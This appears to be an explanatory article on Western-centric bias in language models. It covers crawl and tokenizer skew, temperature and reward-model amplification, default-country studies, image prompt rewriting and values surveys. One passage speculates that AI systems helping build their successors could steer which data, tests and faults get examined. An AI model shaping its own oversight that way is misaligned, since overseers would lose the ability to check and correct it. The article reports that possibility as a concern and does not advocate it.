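# Western-centric bias in AI training data, and whether more capable successors inherit it

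## What is Western bias in an AI system?

Western bias is the tendency of artificial intelligence (AI) systems to work better for people in Western countries than for people elsewhere, to portray Western societies more accurately, and to lean towards values common there. Researchers study it mostly in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These programs learn from text, much of it from the web. Nearly half of the web's content is in English, the native language of about 5% of the world's people.

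Companies often replace their models, and they frequently use the old model in making the new one. A bias in today's models could disappear when they are replaced, or it could carry over to far more capable systems. Which of these happens may well depend on the kind of bias.

### How a language model learns

A language model calculates how likely each word, or part of a word, is to come next in a text. To write a reply, it selects a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It does this with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. To train the network, developers feed it real text, compare its predictions with what actually came next, and adjust the connection strengths slightly so that the predictions would have been closer.

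The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a model into stages. Developers collect text from across the internet and filter it, for instance to remove duplicates and harmful material. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, then runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model, which can continue almost any text. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then rewarding outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that a program can confirm as correct.

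A culture can influence the system at any of these points, depending on who wrote the web pages, what the filter removed, who wrote the example answers, and who rated the results.

### Three things with one name

People use "Western bias" for at least three things, and a model can have one without the others.

A performance gap is a difference in accuracy or usefulness between languages or cultures. *HealMed* (2026) measures one in medicine by testing 14 models on the same questions in nine languages. Two bilingual medical experts checked every translation, so clumsy wording should explain little of the result. Compared with English, average accuracy was 2 to 4 percentage points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese, 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. The five proprietary models did much better, scoring only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in a group made up of Thai, Swahili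 and Zulu than in the better-resourced languages. A Zulu speaker and an English speaker with the same symptoms want the same answer, so bias here just means more mistakes. The gap only loosely matches the divide between Western and non-Western languages, since the models' accuracy was about six points lower than in English for each of Japanese, Chinese and Thai.

A model can show Western bias by describing other cultures inaccurately or superficially, whatever language it writes in. *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) asked Indian readers to mark what seemed wrong in AI-written stories about their own regions. One reader objected to a story in which khakhra, a Gujarati snack that normally comes ready to eat, was freshly cooked for breakfast. In the larger study that followed, annotators found misrepresentations in 88% of the stories. That figure is high partly because the annotation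 scheme also counts clichés, spelling mistakes and lapses in plot.

A model's portrayal of a culture can also be shallow without containing any errors. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) had five models write children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities. They then deleted the words most typical of each nationality until a classifier could no longer tell which nationality a story was written for. This took only 9–17% of the vocabulary, and the remaining text was more similar across nationalities than the full stories were. In the researchers' illustration, Mark stops for coffee in Chicago and Biren stops for tea in Bangalore, and both then go back to return the extra change. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and all the stories were in English.

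A model's cultural default is the culture its output reflects when a prompt names none. In *Fabula* (2026), professional writers who tried out a script-writing tool reported that characters they had deliberately left undescribed came out white and middle-class, with Western names.

A value tilt concerns what the model's own output presents as good, important or normal. In 2021 Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a passage from Australia's firearms law of 1996 and asked for a summary. The passage makes gun ownership a privilege, conditional on public safety. GPT-3's summary warned of the confiscation of all firearms and the end of the right to self-defence, and it urged Australians to tell their representatives to vote against the bill. This misstated the law and reversed its ranking of safety over ownership.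 Johnson and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate a pattern, not as a representative sample, so the case shows that such a reversal can happen but not how often it does. Australia is itself a Western country, so "Western" bias can reflect a much narrower set of values than those of the West as a whole.

### Why they may have different causes and different fates

Performance gaps seem to come at least partly from a shortage of text. They show up on tests with right answers, and developers compete on such tests. Newer models appear to be closing the gaps. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, average translation scores rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for languages with little digital text and from 0.82 to 0.85 for well-resourced languages. The gap narrowed from 0.49 to 0.34, though partly because the well-resourced languages had less room to improve. Frontier models still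 show a gap. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asia, Gemini-3.7-Flash holds up best across languages, but its score still drops from 87.9 in English to 81.7 in low-resource languages.

A lack of knowledge does not explain these wrong depictions very well. When Bhagat and colleagues turned the errors in the models' stories into plain questions, the models answered 76.9% of them correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages. The models had much of the relevant knowledge but did not use it in their stories. Adding more Indian text to the training data might not fix that.

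A Western tilt in a model's values often concerns questions that have no right answer for a more capable model to find, and ordinary capability tests will not detect it. The tilt also seems to depend on both pretraining and post-training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models already have a structure matching human moral categories after pretraining, and that post-training selectively rewires this structure but does not create it. *Value Drifts* (2025) shows that post-training can shift a model's stance, for example from neutrality to support on a question about stopping immigration. The people involved in post-training also matter. OpenAI's early PALMS dataset was meant to bring GPT-3's answers into line with human rights principles, but Johnson and colleagues point out that 74% of the raters it relied on were US citizens.

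A later model could answer medical questions equally well in Zulu and English, yet still give advice about family life based on American norms in both languages.

### Western, WEIRD and English

Much of this research borrows the label WEIRD from psychology, where it stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that behavioural scientists were making claims about all of humanity from samples drawn entirely from WEIRD societies. Their review found substantial variation between populations, with WEIRD people often at the extreme end. More than 90% of participants in psychological experiments still come from the United States, Canada and a few Western European countries. The same populations also write a disproportionate share of the text that models learn from, which is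 why researchers now apply the label to model output.

The researchers who coined the term WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) meant it as a reminder, not a theory. They warned against dividing the world into WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies, since non-WEIRD societies have little in common with one another. They also warned against placing societies on a single scale between the two.

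*Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, cautions that language is also a poor stand-in for culture. For example, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) audits the advice that models give on personal dilemmas in ten countries. It questions the models in English for both Nigeria and the United States, although the two countries score 1.94 and 3.52 on a survey-based scale running from collectivism to individualism.

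### Biased compared with what?

Johnson and colleagues compare bias to the vantage point of a photograph. Every photograph has one, but a viewer can identify it and allow for it. Plum and colleagues even consider some bias desirable, because a model cannot answer from within a culture without adopting that culture's perspective. On either view, calling a model biased means saying that it departs from some standard, and there are several possible standards.

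Suppose someone asks a model whether to turn down a job abroad to stay near ageing parents. Whether the answer is biased depends on the standard used to judge it. One standard is world opinion. Across many such questions, the model's answers should then match the spread of opinion among everyone alive, so India counts for more than France. Another is the user's own society, in which case a person in Lagos and a person in Oslo should perhaps get different answers. A third is the facts, which settle what khakhra is and which drug dose is safe, but not what people owe their parents. A fourth is human rights. Google, for example, took the stated values for its LaMDA model from human rights charters.

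These standards can give different results. A model that gave every user the world's average opinion would score well against the world's population but poorly against the user's own society in almost every country. A percentage for "Western bias" therefore means little unless the reader knows which standard was used.

### How an earlier model can shape a later one

A successor system is a later and more capable model. Its developers may train it from scratch, build it on top of an earlier model, or train it on an earlier model's output. Successors may become much more capable than today's models. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind research agenda, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) see no fundamental obstacle that would limit AI to human-level ability. A bias can pass from one model to the next by five main routes.

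1. Both models learn from the same web. This needs no contact between them at all. If the pages lean one way, each new model meets the same lean, and it may look like inheritance when it is really a common cause.
2. People publish text that a model wrote, and developers later collect it along with everything else. Nobody has to intend this.
3. Developers deliberately train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", a method known as distillation. It is cheap. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Experiments have begun to test which traits travel along with the skills.
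4. A model grades the answers on which another model trains. Whatever the judge happens to prefer becomes something the student gets rewarded for. *HealMed* contains a hint of how this could go wrong. Its AI judge usually gave lower scores on medical questions that experts had put into natural language than on the machine-translated originals, possibly because the judge favoured literal, translated phrasing. There the scores served only for evaluation. As a training signal, they could have taught a model to write translated-sounding Chinese.
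5. AI systems do some of the research that produces their successors. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that this will turn into a runaway feedback loop, and they expect that AI may then have to take over more of the safety work too. A model in that position could influence which data go in, which tests count and which faults anyone looks for.

However a bias enters a model, it can persist (stay about the same size), be amplified (grow), or be removed by someone or something. A bias that stays the same size does more harm in a system with ten times as many users, but this still counts as persistence. The outcome can also vary within a single model. For example, developers might train a bias out of its answers to opinion questions but leave the default names in its stories unchanged.

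### Where the worry came from

Worries about bias in language technology predate chatbots. Word2vec, a program that Google researchers released in 2013, gave each word a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, so words used in similar contexts got similar numbers. Those numbers reflected stereotypes, linking "doctor" to "man" and "nurse" to "woman". Early fixes dealt with particular pairs of words, which was feasible for professions but could not work for attitudes that a writer spreads over a whole paragraph or conveys by leaving something out.

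GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, could write whole paragraphs and was trained on data that was more than 93% English. Most early criticism concerned toxic output. In one 2021 test, GPT-3 associated the word "Muslims" with violence in 66% of 100 attempts, compared with about 15% for "Christians". But at a meeting in October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities had already raised a broader concern, singling out the differences between people's values as a particular challenge for such models.

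Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) took up that problem in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, and the firearms summary comes from their experiments. Team members picked texts with clear values from countries they knew, had GPT-3 summarise each one several times, and compared the shifts with the World Values Survey, a long-running poll of attitudes in 120 countries. In the summaries, a humanitarian appeal by the German chancellor Angela Merkel became a case for immigration control, and Simone de Beauvoir's feminism became dating advice. United Nations documents kept their values better. The team credits their careful consensus wording, but the documents may equally have been close to the values in GPT-3's training data already, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. No one can repeat the experiment exactly, because OpenAI kept changing the model during the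 tests and the original no longer exists. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which returns to this work, places it among the first to describe a model's values as an accent. The 2022 team also asked how developers could avoid "calcifying" today's dominant values in their models and so hindering later moral progress, an early form of the worry that successors will inherit the bias.

*Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 models in Arabic, using 628 prompts drawn from real social media posts and more than 20,000 names, dishes, drinks and other items, each either Arab or Western. Models suggested alcohol for an outing after Islamic prayers, and they tended to begin stories about Arab characters with a birth into "a poor and modest family". Models trained only on Arabic showed the same bias, so Naous and colleagues examined six Arabic training corpora and concluded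 that the amount of Western content in the Arabic text was a likely source.

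## How does skewed data become skewed behaviour?

Several steps separate a web page from a chatbot's answer, and each can introduce a skew or enlarge one that is already there.

### What is on the web

Developers usually start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008 and shares them for free. Common Crawl says more than 80% of GPT-3's training tokens came from its data. It also cites a Mozilla Foundation study, which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used Common Crawl's data. Companies now rarely publish what they train on, so the crawl is only a proxy for current models' training data.

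Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026), in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, report that in July 2026 English was the main language of 40.6% of the crawled pages, Persian of 0.70% and Arabic of 0.65%. English has a larger share when whole websites are counted, with no steady trend. Its share was 55.6% in January 2015, 63.6% in 2022 and 49.4% in 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*.

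Some languages have far more pages than their number of speakers would suggest. The first two columns of figures below come from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), and the last column is their ratio.

| Language | Share of crawled pages | Share of the world's speakers | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
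| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

English has the most text in total, but Japanese and German have more per speaker, so a country's wealth may matter more than whether it is Western. The language people choose to write in online also matters. Basque, with about 750,000 speakers, has roughly five times the crawl share of Tagalog, with about 80 million, and *M-GATE* attributes Tagalog's low share to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet. English text in the crawl can therefore come from the Philippines.

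Web addresses roughly indicate which region pages come from. In Common Crawl's 2026 figures, 29.7% of pages have a European ending such as .de, 8.9% an Asian one and 0.6% an African one. Africa's share has more than tripled since 2014. But about 45% of pages have addresses ending in .com or .net and could come from anywhere.

Common Crawl's data is already a selection of the web. Its software prioritises sites close to the core of the web's network of links, which probably disadvantages local sites that few others link to. Its language-identification program recognises only 160 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

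Developers then filter the crawl for quality. For GPT-3, OpenAI scored pages partly by how closely they resembled pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. A page can fail such a test because it is spam, or because Reddit's mostly English-speaking users would seldom link to anything like it. This kind of selection can greatly change the mix of languages. GPT-3's training data was more than 93% English, and over 80% of it came from Common Crawl. Even if all the other data was in English, about nine-tenths of the Common Crawl data must have been too, while less than half of a recent unfiltered crawl is in English.

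### How a tokenizer splits text

Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list. To build the list, developers typically start with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merge the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in other languages stay in fragments.

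The tokenization premium is the number of tokens a text takes in some language divided by the number for the same text in English. *Inherited Weights* (2026) calculates it from 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. The measure is slightly noisy, since two Brazilian Portuguese translations of the declaration gave premiums of 1.22 and 1.15 with the same tokenizer.

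The declaration's opening sentence shows the scale. The English version has twelve common words, which normally take one token each. The other two counts are estimates, calculated by multiplying twelve by the average premiums that *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Language | Sentence | Average premium | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights | 1.00 | 12 |
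| Swahili | Watu wote wamezaliwa huru, hadhi na haki zao ni sawa | 1.54 | 18 |
| Amharic | የሰው ልጅ ሁሉ ሲወለድ ነጻና በክብርና በመብትም እኩልነት ያለው ነው | 7.37 | 88 |

The Amharic sentence has 34 letters, so this is between two and three tokens per letter. Computers store each Ethiopic letter as three bytes, and a tokenizer that has no token for a letter encodes its bytes instead.

Companies charge by the token, so an Amharic speaker pays about seven times as much as an English speaker for the same content. A model can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so about a seventh as much Amharic text fits. In training, a billion tokens of Amharic contain about a seventh as much content as a billion tokens of English.

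*The African Language Tax* did not find that a higher premium went with lower accuracy. GPT-4o scored 59.3% in Amharic, close to the median for the languages tested, 69.1% in Hausa (premium 1.35) and 74.4% in Swahili. The paper's explanation, that accuracy depends mainly on the amount of training data, fits Swahili better than Hausa. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) lists crawl shares of 0.0104% for Swahili, 0.0033% for Amharic and 0.0027% for Hausa. Hausa has slightly less text than Amharic but scores about ten points higher, so something besides the volume of web text must also affect accuracy.

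Premiums depend partly on how much effort a developer makes. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites earlier research that found premiums of up to 15. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports a premium of 1.56 for Bengali with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but about 4.5 with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral, two model families that anyone can download. People who run a free model on their own computer to avoid fees may therefore face the larger penalty. Developers can also repair a tokenizer after training. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) added single tokens for characters that had previously taken several. In tests on 12 languages, a small Llama model often ended up in a similar internal state whether it received the shorter input or the original.

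### What pretraining picks up and what it misses

Pretraining improves a model's average prediction over the whole corpus. A fact that appears in three documents barely affects that average compared with one that appears in a million, and the adjustments that would store the rare fact compete with adjustments for everything else. This is why models learn rare facts poorly even when the facts are in the data.

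*M-GATE* reports a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality in a language and the logarithm of that language's share of the crawl. On a logarithmic scale, going from 0.01% to 0.1% of the crawl is as large a step as going from 1% to 10%. If the relationship is causal, a modest amount of new text could considerably improve translation for a language with little text, while more English text would do little for English.

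Norms are harder to learn than vocabulary. After losing at Japan's national high-school baseball tournament, players take home sand from in front of their bench. *Extended Japanese Commonsense Morality Dataset with Masked Token and Label Enhancement* (2024) includes a sentence about this custom that GPT-4 Turbo misjudged. A far smaller model, fine-tuned on about 31,000 Japanese sentences with moral labels, judged it correctly. The smaller model trailed GPT-4 Turbo by 7.7 points on the full test, but by only 3.1 on Japan-specific sentences.

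That custom is famous enough for people to write about, but many norms hardly appear in text because people seldom explain what everyone around them already knows. Visitors explain such things in travel guides and blog posts, so a model may learn about some societies largely from outsiders. More text in the local language doesn't necessarily help. Naous and colleagues found plenty of Western content in Arabic corpora. *Multilingual != Multicultural* compares models' answers with opinion surveys in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, and finds no consistent link across model families between skill in a language and agreement with the opinions of its speakers.

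Some models also favour English in their internal processing. Researchers can read off which word a network would produce if it stopped partway through its layers. Chris Wendler and colleagues did this in 2024 with Meta's Llama 2, whose training data was about 90% English. When the model was asked to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese, its middle layers favoured the English word "flower", and the Chinese word became the most likely output only near the end. The team interpreted this to mean that the model works with abstract concepts that are closer to English than to other languages. In 2025, Anthropic researchers similarly reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku used many of the same internal features for English, French and Chinese, but that these features had stronger connections to English output.

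This could be one way English-language associations get into answers in other languages. A concept like "wedding" might carry the associations of the English word, whatever the language of the reply. Neither experiment tested this, and a shared concept could just as well help a model apply what it learned in one language to another.

### How a mild majority becomes a uniform default

Suppose 60% of the training passages that describe a wedding without saying where it takes place describe a Western one. A model that has learned this proportion perfectly gives a Western continuation a probability of 60%. If the program picks continuations at random according to their probabilities, 60% of the weddings it describes are Western, as in the data. If it always picks the most likely continuation, all of them are Western.

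Most chatbots operate in between. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favours likely continuations. The program raises each option's original probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 1, the Western share stays at 60%. It rises to 69% at 0.5 and 88% at 0.2, and approaches 100% as the temperature falls towards zero.

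An option doesn't need a majority to be picked every time. Suppose 60% of the text is Western, divided equally among four countries with 15% each, and Japan has 20%. A program that always picks the most likely country will pick Japan.

### Who writes and rates the answers

In post-training, the model learns from a much smaller set of texts, so the people who write them have more influence per page. English dominates the public datasets even more than the web. On Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, English-only datasets make up 57.4% of the volume, multilingual datasets that include English another 29.8%, and Arabic 0.2%, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. English-only datasets also account for 79.4% of downloads. These figures cover all datasets on the site, not only those for post-training, and the large companies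 also pay for private data, whose authors they seldom describe.

Persian, for example, has plenty of raw text but little of this later material. Mortazavi and colleagues describe one public Persian corpus of 72.9 billion tokens but find that data on which answers Persian speakers prefer is limited. A developer can therefore pretrain a model on Persian and still have to rely largely on speakers of other languages to define a good answer.

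Ratings can also turn a mild majority into a near-uniform default. Developers often use them to train a reward model, which scores each answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a direct refusal of a relative's request and 40% prefer a tactful evasion. In the standard method, the direct answer scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The chatbot then learns to produce high-scoring answers, subject to a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from its earlier behaviour. The best compromise multiplies the odds of the direct answer by e^(0.41/β).

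With β equal to 1, a chatbot that started out evenly divided ends up giving the direct answer 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. With β equal to 0.1, it does so 98% of the time, so the answer preferred by the other 40% appears only 2% of the time, even though no one rated unfairly. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it still exaggerates the majority's preference whenever the penalty is weak.

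### Why the default is so often Japan

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested which countries models choose when a question doesn't specify a place. Their 1,320 questions cover 66 subjects, from family roles to commodity markets. One asks what values shape family life in a place left blank, and tells the model to choose the place and answer briefly. Translations into 24 languages brought the total to 31,680 questions. The models tested came from eight companies and included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-4o-mini then extracted the countries from the answers, and was 98% accurate on the 264 answers the researchers checked by hand.

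On average, 66% of the models' answers named a country where the language of the question is official, with a range from 43% for Cohere's Command-R to 78% for GPT-4o-mini. In the other answers, five of the eight models named Japan most often, two named the United States most often, and Gemini named both equally often. India, China and France came next, well behind. Even in English, the models mentioned Japan more often than the United States, 2,893 times against 2,028 in 10,560 answers.

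The study's title somewhat overstates the pattern. Outside English and Japanese, Japan leads the United States in 11 languages, and the United States leads in the other 11, including Korean, Persian, Swahili and Hausa. By subject, the United States comes first for geography and the economy, while Japan drops to third or fourth for politics and history.

Models named more countries when answering in languages with more web text (the rank correlation with crawl share was 0.84). In English, 31% of answers were about a country where English is official, compared with 83% for Assamese, a language of north-eastern India. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues suspect that answers in languages like Assamese focus on countries where the language is official because the models have less to draw on, though an Assamese speaker may welcome answers about India.

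To find out when the preference arises, the researchers compared eight pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, using only the English questions. After post-training, average mentions of Japan rose from 148 to 341, and they increased in every pair. Average mentions of the United States rose from 299 to 343, but they fell in four of the eight pairs. Mentions became less evenly spread across countries in seven pairs.

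Part of the increase occurs because base models fail more often to give a usable answer, on 243 questions on average compared with 13 after post-training. Per 100 usable answers, mentions of Japan rise from about 14 to 26, while those of the United States fall from 28 to 26. On these figures, post-training mostly brought Japan up to the level the United States already had.

The developers of the OLMo models also release versions from the middle of post-training, which makes it possible to narrow down the cause further. Most of the change comes during supervised fine-tuning, when the model is trained on example answers, and later stages undo little of it. In OLMo-2-7B, mentions of the United States rose from 97 to 520 at this step, while mentions of Japan rose only from 64 to 130. In its successor, Olmo-3-7B, mentions of Japan rose from 35 to 395 and those of the United States from 186 to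 212. Two generations from the same developer came to favour different countries, which suggests that the example answers matter a great deal. The researchers did not examine those answers, so nobody knows which of them are responsible.

Base models also need a different prompt, with worked examples to imitate, which could distort the comparison. When the team gave the post-trained OLMo models the same prompt, Japan and the United States remained prominent.

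Western pretraining data doesn't fully determine which countries a model favours, because post-training also changes the preference. Pretraining does seem to create an American lean. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B mentioned the United States 606 times across 1,320 questions. Post-training then raised a non-Western country to the same level. It also raised mentions of China in the three Qwen models, which are Chinese-made, while mentions of China fell in all five of the other models.

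Japan, however, is well represented in the data. It has every feature in the WEIRD label except being Western, and its language has the highest ratio of pages to speakers in the table above. English-language writing may also treat Japan as a standard example of a distinctive culture, making a model likely to pick Japan when told to choose a place for a question about customs. No one has tested this explanation.

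The experiment also measures only which place a model picks when told to pick one, which is narrower than its cultural defaults in general. A model could name Japan here and still make undescribed characters white and middle-class, as in *Fabula*. All eight main models date from 2024 or 2025, and several are their companies' smaller versions, so newer models may pick different places.

### Prompt rewriting in image generators

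A company can also add skew after training. Many image generators pass the user's request to a language model, which rewrites it in more detail before the image model receives it. Users of the commercial systems usually cannot switch this off or see the rewritten request. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) notes that open-source developers have also adopted the technique.

In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) audited this step in OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen 4. Their benchmark, WORLDVIEW, has 280 everyday prompts such as "a living room". Each appears once in English with no country and in 31 combinations of language and place, for a total of 8,960 prompts. The team converted every rewritten prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how far naming a place moved it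 from the version with no country. A score of 0 means no change.

Naming the United States in the prompt changed the results least, with scores from 0.21 to 0.31 across the three systems, followed by the United Kingdom with 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with the prompt in Finnish, reached 0.47. So when a prompt asks for a living room without naming a country, the result is closest to an American living room. Part of the difference may come from language, since the prompt with no country was in English and most of the others were not.

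A living room in Cairo should look different from one in Chicago, so a large change isn't necessarily bad. The team therefore also checked whether the rewriting kept inserting the same few words. For Finland, it added snow, pine and birch even to prompts about advertising and politics. For Egypt, it added pyramids and sphinxes, and for Mexico, sombreros and mariachi bands. The rewriting was most uniform for Switzerland and the Nordic contexts, where at least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77–96% of prompts. These are rich European countries, so the division here is more between the default country and almost all others than between the West and the rest.

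To test whether the rewriting caused the clichés in the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave original and rewritten prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India to two image models that don't rewrite prompts. Kangaroos and the outback became typical of the Australian images, and pubs and cobblestones of the British ones, only with the rewritten prompts. For India, the models produced bindis and dhotis with both sets of prompts, and the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. The rewritten prompts in this test came from only one system, GPT-Image-1.5, though a smaller experiment on Switzerland gave a similar result.

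If the rewriting step adds a kangaroo to the prompt, better training images would not remove it, but a company could change that step without retraining the image model.

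## Whose values do the models express?

Researchers usually test whose values a model expresses by giving it a questionnaire written for people and comparing its answers with those of people in many countries. The answers tend to resemble those of people in rich Western societies, even when the model comes from China. But small changes to the prompt can change a model's answers a lot, so the evidence that models lean Western is much stronger than the evidence for how far any one model leans.

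### Placing a model on a map of cultures

Many of these studies use the World Values Survey and the Inglehart-Welzel map, which plots each country's survey results on two axes. The first axis runs from survival values, which prioritise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity, gender equality and environmental protection. The second runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values.

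*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that ten survey questions determine the position. They cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, the aims a country should have, and the qualities children should learn at home. A statistical method called factor analysis reduces the ten answers to two scores. A country scores as traditional if most people say that God is very important and abortion is never justifiable, and as self-expressive if most people trust strangers and have signed a petition.

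Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models on this map, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They told each model that it was "an average human being", asked it the ten questions in English, and repeated this with nine other wordings, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen". They tested GPT-3 with only the first wording, because OpenAI had withdrawn the model by then. They calculated each model's two scores in the same way as a country's and measured the straight-line distance from the model to each of 107 countries and territories. Bias here means the model's distance from a particular country, so the standard is the user's own society.

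GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, and its average distance from a country was 2.42. All five models leaned towards self-expression. They differed on the secular-traditional axis, with no trend over time. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the world average. Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict its behaviour in ordinary conversations.

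Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, used much more of the survey. They compared a GPT model's answers on 262 variables with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model answered each question 1,000 times. Its answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. They were farthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The model's answers also tracked a country's average answers less closely the more culturally distant that country was from the United States, with a correlation of -0.70 across 49 nations.

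The model's answers were closest to those of Western countries but did not quite match any country's. When the researchers split the variation between countries into separate patterns, the model was an outlier on the third and fourth largest.

### Western or rich?

Atari and colleagues found an even stronger correlation, 0.85, between a country's similarity to the model and the logarithm of its income per person. Western countries are mostly rich, so this correlation alone can't separate the role of wealth from that of Western culture.

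Qi, Papyshev and colleagues tried to separate them in *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025). They put 47 World Values Survey questions to GPT-3.5 Instruct and recorded the probability it gave to each possible answer. For each of 64 countries and territories, they measured how much probability they would have to move along the answer scale, and how far, to turn the model's distribution into the population's. They then used all five parts of the WEIRD label to predict this distance.

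Only income and being Western made an independent difference to how closely the model agreed with a population. Income had the larger standardised coefficient, at -0.47, compared with -0.32 for being Western. The coefficients are negative because a smaller distance means better agreement. Education, industry and democracy added nothing clear once the other factors were included. The model represented some non-Western populations relatively well, including those of East Asian countries and Russia.

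It is not very certain which of the two coefficients is larger. Their p-values, 0.004 and 0.047, imply that each has a margin of error larger than the difference between them. It is also hard to compare a yes-or-no variable like "Western" with a continuous one like income. The safer conclusion is that wealth matters in addition to being Western, which fits the large amount of Japanese and German text on the web. The study used an old model because newer ones refused more questions and gave nearly all the probability to one answer, so its results may not apply to current models.

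Qi and colleagues also tested whether internet use explains the pattern. A country's number of internet users was unrelated to agreement. The share of its population online did not explain the effect of wealth, but ratings of internet freedom explained part of it. Having many people online therefore doesn't seem to be enough to increase agreement, perhaps because censorship limits what they can publish or because many of them write little public text. But internet freedom correlates with many other features of a society, including its values, so this is weak evidence about the training data.

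### How well models estimate other societies' values

A model can also misjudge what other people value, whatever values its own answers express. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) measures this error by comparing models' estimates for 48 countries with the answers of 90,802 people who live there.

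Dolan (2026) describes the design in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. The participants rated statements from one to five on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to predict how the average person in each country would rate the same statements. They repeated each query ten times, which produced 103,680 answers, and ran similar tests with Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini Pro.

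The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. GPT-4o was still more accurate for Western nations, according to UMass Amherst (2026), the university of two of the researchers. The largest errors were for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models also generally put too much weight on care and too little on purity.

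Some of the gap in overall concern could come from how people use rating scales. If people in one country choose "five" more readily than people in another, whatever the statement, a model that gives moderate ratings will seem to underestimate their moral concern. But that would not explain why the errors differ between care and purity. The participants also answered online, so they may be more educated and more globally connected than other people in their countries.

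The researchers ruled out the test being in English as the reason the models do badly. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations. The researchers found the same pattern with a different questionnaire, which covered 63 countries and was based on forms of cooperation such as family loyalty and reciprocity.

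These are factual errors, unlike the tilt on the Inglehart-Welzel map. A model could learn exactly what Moroccans value and still give answers typical of Finns when the prompt doesn't mention Morocco.

### How much of a model's position is noise?

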